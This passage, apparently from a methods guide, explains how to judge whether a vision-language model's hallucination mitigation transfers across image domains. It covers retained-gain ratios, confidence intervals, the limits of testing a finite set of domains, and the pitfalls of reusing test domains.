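| Partial transfer | 30% → 15% | 40% → 34% | 0.4 | 50%, 15% |
| Harm | 30% → 15% | 40% → 44% | −0.27 | 50%, −10% |
| Small source gain | 30% → 29% | 40% → 36% | 4.0 | 3%, 10% |

The retained gain is only 0.13 because the new domain had little hallucination to remove. The method halved hallucination in both domains, but no method could have gained more than 4 points in the new one. The low ratio is therefore not evidence of overfitting, though the practical benefit is still small. The developer could run a more informative test on harder images from the new domain. If they choose images on which the untreated model failed, they would need to generate new untreated answers for comparison. Some answers would improve on a second try even without the mitigation, and reusing the original failures would count that improvement as part of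 the mitigation's gain.

In **partial transfer**, the target has plenty of hallucination left to reduce, but both the absolute and relative gains are smaller than on the source. The method may have learned something specific to the source, or the target's errors may be harder to fix. Training the same method on target data helps tell these apart. For example, the source-trained version might lower the target's hallucination rate from 40% to 34%. If the target-trained version only reaches 33%, the method can achieve little more there, which suggests the errors are harder to fix. If it reaches 20%, the source-trained version got only 6 of the 20 points available, which suggests it learned something specific to the source. The target-trained version is only for diagnosis, and its results shouldn't influence the settings of the source-trained one.

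An increase in hallucination in one domain matters even if the average across domains improves, so developers should report results for every domain and name the worst. They should also check coverage before calling the increase harm, because the model may be describing more of each image.

**Small source gain.** The retained gain of 4.0 comes from dividing by a source gain of only one point, so one more point on the source would halve it. A small denominator also inflated performance gap recovered in the weak-to-strong experiments. When the interval on the source gain includes zero, it is better to report the two gains without their ratio. Unlike the Net Transfer Score, the retained gain is also not meaningful when the mitigation makes the source worse, because losses in both domains produce a positive ratio.

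An interval that includes zero doesn't by itself show that the gain survived. With 50 images, for example, the interval for the difference between gains ran from −10 to 28 points. To claim that the gain survived, a developer should decide in advance how much loss is acceptable, such as 3 points, and then show that the whole interval lies below that limit.

### Can any finite set of domains prove transfer?

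A mitigation that works on photographs, charts and documents may still fail on satellite images, and testing it on satellite images would leave some other domain untested. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make the related point that choosing settings by leaving out one domain at a time assumes that the training and test domains come from a common population.

Under that assumption, it's possible to calculate how little a few successes prove. Suppose a developer picks $k$ domains at random from the population, and the mitigation works in all of them. With 95% confidence, the share of domains in which it fails is at most

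$$1 - 0.05^{1/k}.$$

If a mitigation's gain survives in every domain tested, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of domains where it fails is 63% after three domains, 45% after five and 26% after ten. Getting the limit below 5% takes 59 domains, all successful. More images per domain don't lower the limit, because they only make each domain's result more certain. The limit also assumes that the domains are a random sample, which benchmarks aren't. Researchers tend to use domains for which images and labels are easy to get, and these may resemble each other more than they resemble the domains where people will use the model.

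The objection rules out a general claim of transfer, but most developers need only a narrower one. A hospital that wants a model to describe X-rays can test it on its own X-rays, and doesn't need to know whether the gain holds on satellite images. Failures are also more informative than successes, since one clear failure refutes a claim that a method works everywhere.

Evidence about why a method works can support a somewhat broader claim about where it will work. If a reward model stays accurate when the text is misleading but loses accuracy when the image is missing, that suggests it uses the image. This gives more reason to expect it to work on new images than accuracy on three benchmarks alone. But the new images may require visual skills the model lacks.

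Reusing a test domain weakens the evidence further. If a mitigation fails on charts and its developers revise it until it works there, charts have become part of the development data. The revised mitigation then needs a test on a domain the developers didn't use to revise it.
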